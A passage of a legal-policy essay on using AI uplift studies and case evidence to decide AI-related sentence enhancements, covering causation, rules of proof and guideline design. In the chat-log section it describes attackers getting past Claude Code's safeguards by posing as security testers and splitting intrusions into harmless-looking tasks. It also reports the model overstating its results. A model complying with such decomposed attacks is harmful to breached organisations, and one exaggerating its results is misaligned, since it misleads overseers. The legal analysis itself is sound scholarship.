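The formula applies to events that either happen or do not, so it does not work with average scores. Putting Anthropic's figure of 2.53 into it gives 60%, but this is not a probability of necessity. Suppose a plan works only if it earns 90 points out of 100. Without AI, one person in ten earns 90 and the others earn about 18 each, for an average of 25. With AI, one person in ten still earns 90, but the others earn 60 each, for an average of 63. The average is two and a half times as high, but one plan in ten works in each group, so the risk ratio is 1 and the lower bound is zero.

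A prosecutor might try to avoid the arithmetic by arguing that the crime was impossible without AI. Toxic-injury law has a similar idea, the "signature disease", which occurs only in people exposed to one substance, so the diagnosis proves the cause. The current Reference Manual's two examples are asbestosis and a vaginal cancer in young women whose mothers took the drug DES. Tortini's *Signature Diseases in the New Reference Manual* (2026) objects that doctors knew of this cancer before they gave DES to pregnant women, and that asbestosis often looks the same as other lung diseases.

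Claims that something was possible only with AI need the same scrutiny. If none of 76 beginners completes a task without AI, the true success rate without AI could still be as high as 4%. If 8% succeed with AI, the AI might have no more than doubled the success rate.

### A chemist and a beginner

Suppose two defendants used the same AI model to make the same poison, and both succeeded. One is a trained chemist and the other has never worked in a laboratory. A large trial with equal numbers of chemists and beginners gives these invented results:

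| Participants | Without AI | With AI | Risk ratio | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 5% | 25% | 5 | 80% to 100% |
| Chemists | 70% | 75% | 1.07 | 7% to 40% |
| Everyone | 37.5% | 50% | 1.33 | 25% to 100% |

The beginner probably needed the AI, and the chemist probably didn't. The probability that the chemist needed it is at most 40%, because only 30% of chemists fail without AI, so at most 30 of every 75 successes with AI can have depended on it. An uplift trial can therefore help a skilled defendant by showing that the crime would probably have succeeded without AI, which goes further than leaving the prosecution's case unproved.

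The overall ratio of 1.33 describes neither the beginner nor the chemist. A judge who applied the doubling rule to it would refuse the increase for both defendants, although it is at least 80% likely that the beginner needed the AI. If the trial had recruited only beginners, the ratio would be 5, and a careless judge might impose the increase on the chemist too.

Kozinski allowed for this problem with the example of a birth defect linked to both smoking and drinking, with a ratio of 1.5 for smokers. A smoker who never drinks might compare smokers with non-smokers among non-drinkers only, and show that smoking more than doubled her own risk. The children's experts had made no such comparison, so their studies had to "stand or fall on their own".

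The difference between groups can be large in medicine as well. Eaton and colleagues give the example of aflatoxin, a poison that contaminates food. Aflatoxin alone roughly triples the risk of liver cancer, hepatitis B alone raises it about tenfold, and the two together raise it about sixtyfold. Aflatoxin therefore multiplies the risk by about three in people without hepatitis B but by about six in people with it.

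A court cannot assume that beginners gain more from AI than experts do. In OpenAI's 2024 trial with GPT-4, the biologists' accuracy improved more than the students', though neither gain was statistically significant. An expert may know which questions to ask and which answers to distrust.

Real studies may include nobody like either defendant. In Gupta and colleagues' study, participants who wrote chemical plans needed at least one completed college-level course in chemistry or a related subject, but could not have finished a major or minor in the field. These rules would have excluded the chemist, and also the beginner if they had never taken such a course. An expert witness who applied the result to either defendant would be guessing how uplift changes with training.

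Even if a trial recruited the right sort of beginner, its participants would still differ in other ways, such as their experience with chatbots. Applying the trial's average effect to one defendant therefore requires a further inference.

The legal scholars David Faigman, John Monahan and Christopher Slobogin call this step "group to individual" inference, or G2i. They distinguish framework evidence, which supports a general proposition, from diagnostic evidence, which supports applying that proposition to the person in court. A researcher who ran a good trial may be well qualified to explain what AI does for beginners but have no reliable way to tell whether it did the same for this defendant. The judge should not assume that an expert qualified to give framework evidence can also give diagnostic evidence.

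### Offenders choose their tools

The probability of necessity concerns offenders who chose to use AI, whereas researchers decide which participants in an uplift trial get it. People who choose AI may be more or less capable than those who do not.

Imagine 1,000 people who attempt the same crime. Half choose to use AI, and 50 of those 500 succeed. A trial with the same mix of people shows that 4% would succeed if nobody had AI. Assume that AI never makes anyone fail. The trial alone doesn't show how many of the 50 would have succeeded without AI, because that depends on who chose to use it.

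| | Weaker offenders choose AI | Stronger offenders choose AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI users who succeed | 50 of 500 | 50 of 500 |
| Others who succeed | 35 of 500 | 5 of 500 |
| Successes if nobody had AI | 40 of 1,000 | 40 of 1,000 |
| AI users who would succeed anyway | 5 | 35 |
| AI users' successes that needed AI | 45 of 50 (90%) | 15 of 50 (30%) |

The fourth row is the third minus the second, because offenders who did not use AI would do equally well if AI did not exist. Comparing the AI users' 10% with the trial's 4% gives 60% in both cases, which is wrong both times. Comparing AI users with the other offenders is worse, giving 30% in the first case, where the true figure is 90%, and 90% in the second, where it is 30%.

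This calculation follows Tian and Pearl, who show that experiments and real-world records together can reveal more than either alone. The records a court would need hardly exist. Police learn mostly about offenders who succeed or get caught, and they rarely know how many others tried and gave up, or whether they used AI. It is also hard to say which kind of selection is more common. Beginners have the most reason to rely on a chatbot, but people who are good with computers may be quicker to adopt one.

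### But-for cause or contribution

The probability of necessity matches what lawyers call but-for cause, meaning that the result would not have happened without the act. In *Burrage v. United States*, Justice Scalia (2014) required this kind of cause to increase a sentence in a drug case. Marcus Burrage had sold heroin to Joshua Banka, who died after a binge that also included oxycodone and other drugs. Federal law sets a minimum of 20 years if death "results from" the drug the defendant sold. Two experts testified that the heroin had contributed, but neither could say that Banka would have lived without it. The trial judge told the jury that a contributing cause was enough, and the Supreme Court reversed the conviction on that charge.

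Scalia used a baseball example: a first-inning home run is the reason a team wins 1 to 0, but nobody would say so if the team wins 5 to 2. Similarly, the beginner probably needed AI to succeed, while the chemist probably could have succeeded without it. But a but-for cause doesn't have to act alone. If a beginner needed both the AI and an accomplice, the AI is still a but-for cause, because the accomplice's help alone would not have been enough.

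The government wanted a looser test that included causes that merely contributed to the death. Scalia asked whether it would be enough that the drug made death 50% more likely, or 15%, or 5%, and answered, "Who knows." A prosecutor who offered an average uplift of 15% as proof that AI contributed to a crime would face the same question.

*Burrage* would not automatically govern an AI enhancement. It interpreted the words "results from", and Scalia noted that Congress could have written "contributes to" instead. The finding also raised Burrage's minimum sentence, so a jury had to make it beyond a reasonable doubt, which an ordinary guideline increase does not require. Still, if a rule applied when a loss "resulted from" the use of AI, a court would probably read it the same way.

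The Supreme Court accepted a looser test three months later in *Paroline v. United States*. Doyle Paroline had possessed two images of a child being sexually abused. As an adult, the victim sought nearly $3.4 million from him for lost income and treatment. Thousands of other people had the images too, so her losses would have been about the same without him. Under a but-for test, she could have recovered almost nothing from any of them. Justice Kennedy's majority opinion allowed her restitution from Paroline, but only in an amount that reflected his relative role in causing her losses.

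That reasoning does not transfer well to AI. In *Paroline*, a strict test would have left a victim without compensation, while a fraudster who used AI goes to prison for the fraud whichever test applies. Scalia made a similar point about drug dealers, who still face a substantial sentence if prosecutors cannot prove that their drug caused the death. A contribution test for AI would also cover almost any use, because even correcting a spelling mistake contributes something.

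A but-for test has to compare the crime with one committed without any AI. If a defendant asked three chatbots and each gave a working answer, none of the three was necessary, although AI as a whole may have been. The test must also account for time, because a beginner who succeeded in a month with AI might have succeeded in a year without it. In homicide, but-for cause has to mean that the victim would not have died when they did, since everyone dies eventually. A court could likewise treat AI as a but-for cause if the crime would otherwise have happened later, but a person who saved eleven months of study seems less dependent on AI than one who would never have succeeded without it.

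### Punishing the risk

Supporters of an enhancement can reply that a crime's danger depends on its risk, so the court need not decide what caused the result. The guidelines already punish risk in places, such as by adding two levels if a defendant recklessly creates a substantial risk of death or serious injury while fleeing the police, even if nobody gets hurt. If an AI enhancement punished added risk, the prosecution would only have to show that AI made success more likely when the defendant acted. The average effect for similar people is direct evidence of that.

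This risk reading fits Monaco's phrase better than a but-for test does. It also covers failed attempts, where the case for an enhancement is strongest. If the police arrest a hacker before the break-in, the probability of necessity cannot be calculated, because it applies only after a success, but the AI may still have raised the hacker's chances from 5% to 25%. The risk reading also gives a sensible result in the phishing example, where AI might explain why one victim clicked even though it did not make the fraud more dangerous.

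The judge would still have to choose which group to average over. In the poison example, AI added 20 percentage points to the risk for beginners and 5 for chemists, so an average over both would again mislead. Even among beginners, volunteers may gain a different amount from the same model than people determined enough to commit the crime. The average is enough only if the people in the trial resemble the defendant in the ways that affect success.

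Some people will object to basing a defendant's sentence on how well strangers did in an uplift study. The law often accepts this when it punishes risk. For example, a racing driver who speeds gets the same fine as anyone else, however safely they can drive. The objection is stronger if the risk never arose in the defendant's case. Suppose two beginners ask a chatbot the same questions, but one follows the answers while the other ignores them and works from a textbook. The study's average is the same for both, but a court might be able to tell from their chat logs and notes that AI added nothing to the second one's crime.

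## Evidence from the case itself and the rules of proof

Investigators may have the defendant's chat log, files and work history, and an expert can try to repeat the crime with and without the AI. This evidence is about the defendant, so it avoids part of the problem with averages. The court must still infer what the defendant would have done without AI, and the rules of proof determine how sure of that it has to be.

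### Chat logs

A chat log is the best record of the help a defendant received. It shows the questions, answers, refusals and usually the times. If a chatbot suggested a change to a program at 9:40 and the changed program was on the defendant's computer at 9:55, the defendant almost certainly used the advice.

The log is weaker evidence of whether the defendant needed the advice. An experienced programmer who wants to save time may type the same request as a beginner who doesn't know how to start. People also lie to chatbots. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to break into computer networks. The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defenses, and they split the attack into small tasks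 that each looked harmless. Someone who read only one of those conversations might have mistaken the break-in for a security audit.

The model's output also needs checking. During the same attacks, Claude's output often overstated its results, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as a critical discovery. If a chat log includes a model's claim that it broke into a server, the server's records are better evidence of whether it did.

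A log may also be incomplete. Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude. A defendant may also have used another chatbot, watched videos or asked a friend. A court that has only one company's records will tend to overestimate how much that company's model helped.

### Training, failed attempts and existing files

If a defendant failed several times without AI and then succeeded with it, that may be only weak evidence that the AI helped. Someone with a 20% chance of success on every attempt, with or without AI, would fail three times in a row about half the time (0.8³ = 51%). The defendant may also have learned from the earlier failures. The pattern is much more persuasive if the defendant got stuck at the same step each time and the log shows the model solving that step.

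Records of education and employment help establish what the defendant could do before using AI, but they don't show self-taught skills. Reichert, the truck driver who modified game consoles, would have looked like a beginner from these records.

An expert can also compare the model's important answers with what the defendant already had. An answer probably added little if a tutorial the defendant saved a month earlier contains the same instructions. But if the model found a mistake in the defendant's own code, it gave help that no tutorial could have given. The length of the answers is a bad measure of how much they helped, because one corrected line that makes a program run can help more than a hundred pages of background.

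The defense usually argues that the information was on the internet anyway. An expert who already knows the answer can find it there in two minutes, but that is weak evidence that a beginner could, since a beginner doesn't know what to search for or which of two conflicting guides to believe. A fairer test would give people with training similar to the defendant's a few hours to look for the answer without telling them what it is.

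### Repeating the task with and without the model

The most informative evidence would be a reconstruction, in which an expert obtains the version of the model that the defendant used, with the same safeguards and settings, and builds a harmless copy of the target. The expert then randomly assigns people with about the same training as the defendant to attempt the task with or without the model. Because this small uplift trial is designed around one crime, it should fit the case better than a published study.

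Suppose 6 of 10 testers succeed with the model and 1 of 10 succeeds without it. By the lower-bound formula, at least 83% (5 ÷ 6) of the successes with the model needed it. With so few testers, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time even if the model made no difference. A court would have good reason to want more testers, but each one costs money.

Reconstruction is most practical for hacking, because an expert can copy a small network onto a few computers, while nobody can restage a phone call to a particular victim. Even for hacking, the AI company may have withdrawn the model or tightened its filters by the time of sentencing. The testers also know that somebody has already succeeded, which may keep them working longer than a person who fears the task is impossible.

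A cheaper method is to enter the defendant's prompts into the model again. Language models can answer the same prompt differently each time, so one repetition is not enough. If a useful answer appears in 30 of 100 repetitions, the defendant was fairly lucky to get it. That luck matters under a rule about risk, because the model was less helpful than it would seem from the log alone. It matters less under a but-for test, since the log is proof that this defendant got the answer.

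A single expert's failure to carry out the crime without AI is weak evidence, though prosecutors may be tempted to offer it. It is a sample of one, and the expert had no reason to want to succeed.

### AI's share of the work

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work in the 2025 espionage campaign. That figure doesn't show how much uplift Claude provided, because uplift depends on what would have happened without the AI. A prosecutor could still easily present the figure as a measure of how much AI added to the crime.

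The share is also hard to define. Anthropic inferred it from the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity. In its example of finding and exploiting a weakness, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. Measured by time alone, the human share would be 3% or 4%. Counting decisions would give the humans a larger share, since they chose the targets, approved the break-ins and decided which data to take.

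The invented figures below show how little the share reveals about uplift.

| Offender | AI's share of the work | Success without AI | Success with AI | Risk difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced team that hands over its routine work | 85% | 80% | 82% | +2 points |
| Beginner who hands over everything except the choice of target | 85% | 2% | 40% | +38 points |
| Beginner who needs help with one step | 5% | 10% | 60% | +50 points |

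The group Anthropic described was probably closest to the first row. It was well resourced and professionally coordinated, and it relied overwhelmingly on open-source hacking tools that anyone can download. It had to check Claude's claims. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions among roughly 30 targets. A state agency with trained staff could have attempted the same break-ins without AI.

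Without Claude, the group might not have attacked as many targets at once. Claude made thousands of requests, at times several per second, and worked on different targets in parallel. The case that Claude increased the number of targets is therefore stronger than the case that it increased the chance of breaking into any one of them. But the company did not estimate how many targets the group could have attacked with human operators alone. It concluded that less experienced groups could now "potentially" carry out attacks on this scale, which is a prediction about other groups.

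AI may have added more in an earlier case, even though it did less of the work. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organizations and demand ransoms. Humans directed those intrusions much more closely than the later ones, but a criminal without a team would have had nobody else to do the work that Claude did.

The August report also contained a claim much closer to uplift, because it was about what would have happened without AI. Anthropic judged that a person selling ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, could not have built or repaired the core parts of the program without Claude. This may well be right, but the evidence came mainly from the seller's use of Claude and does not show what the seller could have done with leaked code or a hired programmer.

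### The dispute over the Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, hackers stole $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. People immediately disagreed about whether AI had made the theft possible. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) reported that Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said AI is making hacking "so much easier". He made a similar point to the Oxford Union, according to Ingham's *Crypto industry hit by three or four hacks a day* (2026). His claim is about hacking in general, but a court would need evidence about this theft.

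The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026) gives Binance's own account of the attack. In June, an employee downloaded a tool the hackers had tampered with, which exposed the roles of the people who worked on Binance's wallets. In September, the hackers used a fake job interview to get malicious code onto another engineer's computer. On October 20, they used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later, they ran a script that began moving the money.

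Some commentators inferred that the hackers had used AI of their own. Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, acknowledged there was no evidence that AI agents carried out the attack, but thought its speed suggested AI had helped. Speed is weak evidence here because the hackers emptied five wallets of 233 million units of one currency in four minutes, which an ordinary script can do without a language model.

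The Korean lawyer Lee Kwang-wook (이광욱, 2026) argued that the thieves probably used AI because Binance was so hard to break into, but skilled people also break into well-defended companies without AI. Judge Gregory rejected similar reasoning in *Adepoju*, where the trial judge had assumed that a method must have been sophisticated because nobody knew what it was.

The attackers may also have used AI to create the fake employer. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, wondered whether AI had produced the personal photos and videos that helped win the engineer's trust, but noted that Binance's report left this unclear. A deepfake could have mattered in the follow-up interview only if it was a video call, and accounts of it differ. Landymore wrote that it took place over text, while The Straits Times reported a virtual meeting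 with the fictitious company's chief executive.

Ori Segal, who runs a cybersecurity company, took the opposite view in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. He argued that only the use of the victim's own AI was new and that the other steps were classic techniques. "None of it required a model," he said. This is a fair answer to the claim that the theft was impossible without AI. But AI may still have made the classic steps faster or more convincing, which could satisfy a rule about added risk.

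The baseline is harder to set for the internal tool. AI added something if the tool helped the hackers because it could reason about Binance's systems. But if it helped because Binance had given it broad access to employees' computers, an ordinary program with the same access might have done just as well. The tool's activity log could settle this if it survived, but according to Roberts, the hackers destroyed log records that would have helped to show how they got in.

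### Sentences in cases involving AI

Courts have already sentenced people who used AI, but they have not needed to measure how much it helped. In October 2024, the Tokyo District Court sentenced a 25-year-old man with no IT training to three years in prison, suspended for four years, for making malware with chatbots. Japanese press reports said the program was designed to encrypt a victim's files and demand cryptocurrency. The man hid his purpose from several chatbots, combined their answers, and told police he had thought AI could do anything if he asked it.

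A man without training used AI to produce working malware, which looks like a clear example of uplift. The evidence described in those reports was the program, how he had made it and his own statements. The crime was creating the malware, so the court could convict him without deciding whether he could have made it from an online guide or copied somebody else's ransomware. His belief that AI could do anything is better evidence of why he used it than of whether he needed it.

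In a Maryland case, the main question was whether the defendant had used AI at all. In 2024, a recording spread online in which a high school principal seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks. Forensic analysts found signs that it was AI-generated, and police linked the school's athletic director to it partly through searches for AI tools on the school's network. In 2025 he accepted a conviction for disrupting school operations, without admitting guilt, and received four months in jail. The analysts' work could show that the voice was fake, and the court did not have to decide how much less damage a human impressionist would have done.

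In 2023, a British judge considered chat logs when sentencing Jaswant Singh Chail to nine years. Chail had entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. He had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a chatbot companion, and when he told it that he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed. The messages were good evidence of his intent, but they could not establish whether he would have stayed at home without the chatbot's encouragement.

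### What a judge may rely on at sentencing

A federal judge can consider all these kinds of evidence at sentencing. Rule 1101 of the Federal Rules of Evidence exempts sentencing from all of those rules except the ones on privilege. A prosecutor can therefore submit a published uplift study without calling the researchers to testify, and most appeals courts have held that the defendant has no constitutional right to cross-examine them at sentencing.

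The main limit is §6A1.3 of the guidelines, which requires disputed information to have "sufficient indicia of reliability to support its probable accuracy". The parties must also have an adequate opportunity to respond. The usual standard of proof is a preponderance of the evidence. The Ninth Circuit used to require clear and convincing evidence when a finding had an extremely large effect on the sentence, but it abandoned that rule in 2024.

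A recent Arizona decision shows that such limits can matter. Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in a road rage confrontation in 2021, and a jury convicted him of manslaughter. At sentencing, Pelkey's sister played a video she had scripted, in which an AI version of her brother forgave his killer. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026), the judge said "I loved that AI" and called the forgiveness genuine. He imposed 10.5 years, although the prosecution had asked for 9 and the defense for 7.

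In *State v. Horcasitas*, the Arizona Court of Appeals vacated the sentence on September 30, 2026. The state had argued that the video was reliable because the sister knew her brother well and because it matched a statement he had written. The court answered that the video presented her imaginings as his own voice, and no disclaimer could cure this. *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair* (Brown, 2026) explains that the court reviewed the sentence only for fundamental error because Horcasitas had not objected at the hearing. The court still found the sentencing unfair, although it could not tell exactly how much the video had influenced the judge.

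In *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* (Gault, 2026), the sister said that her family had not offered the video as evidence and that no jury saw it. The appeals court still required the video to be reliable because the judge had relied on it.

The decision does not bind federal courts, and a video of a dead man is very different from a randomized trial. The court contrasted the video with graveside photographs in an earlier murder case, because the photographs captured something that had really happened. That distinction favors uplift studies, which also record what real people did. But they do not record whether a particular defendant would have failed without AI. An expert's animation of the defendant struggling and giving up without a chatbot would have much the same fault as the video, even if carefully labeled.

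### When a jury has to decide

The relaxed rules no longer apply if the finding about AI changes the legal limits of the sentence. In *Apprendi v. New Jersey* (2000), a man pleaded guilty to an offense with a maximum sentence of 10 years, and the judge gave him 12 after finding that racial bias had motivated him. The US Supreme Court held that any fact that raises the maximum, other than a prior conviction, must be proved to a jury beyond a reasonable doubt.

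Four years later, *Blakely v. Washington* applied this rule to a state with binding sentencing ranges. The judge had found "deliberate cruelty" in a kidnapping and imposed 90 months, although the facts the defendant admitted allowed at most 53. *Alleyne v. United States* (2013) extended the rule to facts that raise a mandatory minimum. In that case, the minimum rose from five years to seven because someone had brandished a gun.

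These decisions make the form of an AI rule very important.

| Form of the rule | Who finds the facts | Standard of proof | Rules on expert testimony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline enhancement or variance | Judge | Preponderance | Do not apply |
| Higher maximum prison term or fine | Jury | Beyond a reasonable doubt | Apply |
| Higher mandatory minimum | Jury | Beyond a reasonable doubt | Apply |

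The AI Fraud Deterrence Act belongs in the second row because of its higher fines. The Supreme Court held in *Southern Union Co. v. United States* (2012) that *Apprendi* covers criminal fines. A jury would therefore have to find that the defendant acted with the assistance of AI before a judge could impose the higher fine. (Georgia's failed SB 9 would have written proof beyond a reasonable doubt into the bill itself.)

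*Horcasitas* also illustrates this rule. The prosecution had alleged no aggravating factors, so the judge could impose no more than the 10.5-year presumptive term.

A defendant can also admit the fact or give up the right to a jury. More than nine in ten federal defendants plead guilty, so an AI provision of this type would often serve as a bargaining tool. A court might then never test the prosecution's evidence of uplift.

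### One trial by both routes

Suppose a defendant with no laboratory training used a public chatbot in July 2025 and completed a dangerous laboratory task. The prosecutor offers Hong and colleagues' study as evidence that AI made the crime more dangerous.

If the rule is a guideline enhancement, the judge can read the published paper and decide how much weight it deserves. Random assignment and testers who did not know who had used AI clearly support the study's reliability. The outcome depends on how the judge reads "more dangerous". Hong and colleagues' combined estimate gives an 85.5% chance that AI helped beginners at all, which meets the preponderance standard for people like the participants if any increase is enough. The chance of at least a doubling is only about 13%, so the prosecution loses on this evidence if the judge requires an increase that large.

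Evidence about the defendant could change the outcome under a but-for test. On the trial's combined estimate, about 30 of every 100 beginners who succeeded with AI needed it and 70 did not, assuming AI never causes an attempt to fail that would otherwise have succeeded. Suppose the defendant failed repeatedly at one step until the chatbot solved it, and that this pattern appears in half of the people who needed AI but only a tenth of those who didn't. Of the 100 beginners, 15 who needed AI and 7 who didn't would then show the pattern, so the probability that this defendant needed AI rises from 30% to 68%. Nobody has measured how common the pattern is in either group, so a judge would have to estimate the most important numbers. Still, the calculation shows why a good chat log may be more useful than a larger uplift trial.

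If the rule requires a jury, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence also applies. The prosecutor must convince the judge that the expert's testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. Under the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert*, the judge also asks whether anyone has tested and reviewed the method, what its error rate is, and whether the testimony fits the issue the jury must decide.

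The fit between the study and the case is a serious difficulty. The participants were beginners using models from the right period, but those models had no safety filters, and the tasks were safe substitutes performed in a fully equipped laboratory. The judge might admit testimony that AI can help beginners with laboratory work but exclude the opinion that it helped this defendant. In *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court allowed judges to exclude an opinion when the gap between the data and the conclusion is too wide.

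"Error rate" here can mean the chance of a false alarm or the chance of missing a real effect. Hong and colleagues' main comparison would miss a doubling of the odds nearly two times in three. The error rate that matters most to the jury is how often predictions about whether one person needed AI are wrong. That rate is unknown because nobody has a set of defendants for whom the right answer is available.

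If the judge admits the study, the jury must still find the AI element proven beyond a reasonable doubt. Courts do not put a number on that standard, but a 14.5% chance that AI did not help even the average beginner is an obvious source of doubt. The study could support a conviction on that element only alongside strong evidence from the case itself.

Confidentiality is a bigger obstacle at trial than at sentencing. Researchers may refuse to publish weapons-related tasks, prompts or scoring guides, and companies do not give unfiltered models to the public. If the defense asks, the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure require the prosecution to disclose its expert's opinions and the reasons for them before trial. A protective order can let a defense expert inspect dangerous material without making it public. If the researchers still refuse to share it, the judge can exclude the expert's testimony.

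At sentencing, the judge may give the defense only a summary of information that the presentence report omits because disclosing it could cause harm. The defense can dispute the summary but can't check how the researchers scored a failed attempt. An independent reviewer of the kind McCaslin and colleagues recommend would give the judge some assurance, but the defense would still have to trust the reviewer's inspection. A judge who takes §6A1.3 seriously should give a study much less weight if its result depends on material the defense cannot examine.

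Few defendants could afford to repeat the trial. Even if the 153 participants had attended only one four-hour session a week for eight weeks, a repeat would require nearly 4,900 hours of paid work, plus the cost of a laboratory. Court-appointed lawyers can ask for public money to hire an expert, but they could hardly ask for enough to run a trial of this size. Reanalyzing the data is much cheaper. If the researchers share each participant's results and background, a defense statistician can check whether the average differs for people with the defendant's training, or whether it depends on a few participants who did unusually well.

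## Using uplift studies to write the rule instead of deciding the case

Uplift studies measure averages, so courts have trouble applying them to a single defendant. They are easier to use in writing a sentencing guideline, because a guideline applies to everyone who does the same thing. The Sentencing Commission could use the studies to decide which uses of AI deserve longer sentences. A judge would then only have to find that the defendant used AI in one of those ways.

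### Facts about the world and facts about the case

Lawyers call the facts of a particular case, such as who did what and why, "adjudicative facts". One example is that a defendant cloned a grandson's voice to commit fraud. "Legislative facts" are facts about how the world generally works that people rely on when they make or interpret law. If cloned voices make this kind of fraud more likely to succeed, that is a legislative fact. Courts have struggled with legislative facts for more than a century, but according to Proctor (2024), the law professor Kenneth Culp Davis first named the category in 1942.

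Adjudicative facts normally require evidence that the other side can challenge. The committee that drafted *Rule 201* of the Federal Rules of Evidence deliberately left legislative facts out of the rule so that judges could use them without formal proof. The committee's notes give the example of a 1958 case in which the Supreme Court kept an old rule barring one spouse from testifying against the other. The Court thought such testimony would probably destroy almost any marriage, though nobody had proved this. Lawmakers can also act on a guess, so calling something a legislative fact does not make it reliable.

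The committee also mentions a published table of car stopping distances. North Carolina's highest court had used the table to illustrate its reasoning in one case, but disapproved when a trial judge admitted it as evidence in another. Such a table is a sound basis for a speed limit, but weaker evidence of where one driver could have stopped, because that also depends on the brakes, the road and the driver's reactions. Similarly, an uplift study is a better basis for a general rule than for deciding how much more dangerous AI made a particular crime.

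Suppose 1,000 fraudsters a year each phone one victim with a cloned voice, and a good trial shows that cloning raises the success rate from 5% to 20%. Cloning then adds about 150 victims a year. The Commission doesn't need to know which 150, because a penalty meant to deter voice cloning applies to all 1,000 callers. It also doesn't need the trial to show that cloning at least doubles the risk. If cloning raised the success rate only from 5% to 7.5%, there would still be 25 extra victims a year, even though most of the successful callers would have succeeded without it. The Commission would still have to consider whether real offenders gain as much as the volunteers in the trial did.

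The drawback is that a gifted mimic who gained nothing from the software would get the same sentence increase as everyone else, unless the judge granted a variance.

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kimbrough v. United States* (2007), Justice Ginsburg described a similar division of work, in which the Commission can base its decisions on "empirical data and national experience" while the judge knows more about the individual case and defendant. When the Commission wrote the first guidelines, its data included 10,000 presentence reports, which describe what offenders did and what sentences they received. Uplift trials could add estimates of how often the crimes would have succeeded without a particular tool, which presentence reports cannot provide.

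### The comparison with guns

In the Oxford speech, Monaco argued that criminals who use guns get longer sentences because guns make crimes more dangerous, and that AI can make crimes more dangerous too. Eight days later, she wrote to the Sentencing Commission about devices that turn pistols into machine guns. The U.S. Department of Justice raised both subjects again in its July 2024 letter, and what happened to its request about the devices is a useful model for an AI rule.

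The Department argued that conversion devices make guns fire faster and leave the shooter with less control. It also reported that federal agents had collected nearly seven times as many of them in 2021 as in 2017. It complained that the drug guideline added the same two levels for a gun with six bullets as for one with a 20-round magazine and a conversion device.

The U.S. Sentencing Commission responded by adding an enhancement to the firearms guideline, which took effect in November 2025. *Amendment 834* justifies it on the ground that a gun with a conversion device is more dangerous than an identical gun without one, a comparison with a clear baseline. The Commission also found that conversion devices appeared in 4.5% of its cases sentenced under the firearms guideline in fiscal 2023, up from 1% in fiscal 2019. In more than a quarter of the 2023 cases with devices, the defendant had passed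 at least one to someone else.

The enhancement adds two levels for possessing at least four devices or for selling or transferring one, and four levels for possessing 30 or more. A judge counts the devices and does not have to estimate how much faster a particular gun fired. A person who fits a single device to their own pistol gets no increase under the new provision, although the guideline's base levels already treat the device as a machine gun.

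An AI rule could work the same way. Uplift trials would compare results with and without the tool, and sentencing data would show how often offenders use it. The judge would look for a specific act, such as cloning a real person's voice.

However, AI does not make crimes more dangerous through a single mechanism. The Commission's definition covers parts designed "solely and exclusively" to make a machine gun, whereas the same chatbot can write a scam email and a school essay. The measured effects also vary widely between phishing and laboratory work, so no single figure could describe the danger of "using AI".

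AI's effects are also less stable. A conversion device made in 2021 makes a gun fire just as fast today, but a 2021 language model is a poor guide to a current one. AI's effect on fraud also depends on what victims do. If families agreed on a code word for emergency calls, a cloned voice would become less useful even though the software hadn't changed.

Some narrower uses of AI do aid crime in a recognizable way. A cloned voice removes a clue that listeners use to identify a caller. Automated calling is perhaps the closest equivalent to a gun's higher rate of fire, because it lets one person reach thousands of people at once. But the guidelines already add levels for the extra losses and victims.

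Another request in the Department's letter is a better model for an AI rule than the AI request. The Department asked for an enhancement for drug traffickers who use the dark web or similar technology to avoid detection. It explained that the buyer doesn't know who the seller is, pays in cryptocurrency, and receives a package with misleading tracking information. This request specifies a crime, a use of technology and the reason that use makes the crime harder to detect, whereas the AI request applied to any use of AI in any crime.

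### How Congress set the penalty for crack cocaine

Congress has acted before on a belief that something new was "significantly more dangerous", as the Supreme Court later described Congress's 1986 view of crack. Crack, a form of cocaine that people smoke, had first appeared in the major media less than two years earlier, and Congress shortened its usual procedure to pass a law against it. Under that law, a dealer with 5 grams of crack, or 10 to 50 doses, faced the same five-year minimum sentence as a dealer with 500 grams of powder cocaine, or 2,500 to 5,000 doses.

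*Findings, Discussion, and Recommendations* (2002), a chapter of the Sentencing Commission's report to Congress, compared the beliefs behind this 100-to-1 ratio with later evidence.

| Belief in 1986 | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| Crack is especially harmful to unborn children | The effects are identical to those of powder, and milder than people had feared |
| Crack dealing is violent | In 2000, 74.5% of federal crack offenders had no weapon involvement, and 2.3% actively used a weapon |
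| Young people are especially likely to use crack | From 1994 to 1998, fewer than 0.4% of people aged 18 to 25 had used it in the past month, on average |
| Crack is extremely addictive | Smoking crack is more addictive than snorting powder, but injecting powder carries a similar risk |

Congress was therefore right about part of the danger but greatly overestimated its size. The Justice Department still defended the 100 to 1 ratio in 2002, relying heavily on a study whose authors had called that ratio excessive and suggested 2 or perhaps 3 to 1.

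The ratio also punished every crack dealer for what a minority did. The Commission wanted a smaller general difference between the two drugs, with separate enhancements for dealers who used weapons, sold to children or knowingly sold to pregnant women. The Department objected that separate enhancements could not capture all the harm. The Commission answered that the ratio treated all crack offenders as if they had engaged in the worst conduct. An enhancement for any use of AI would likewise treat every offender who used AI like the worst ones.

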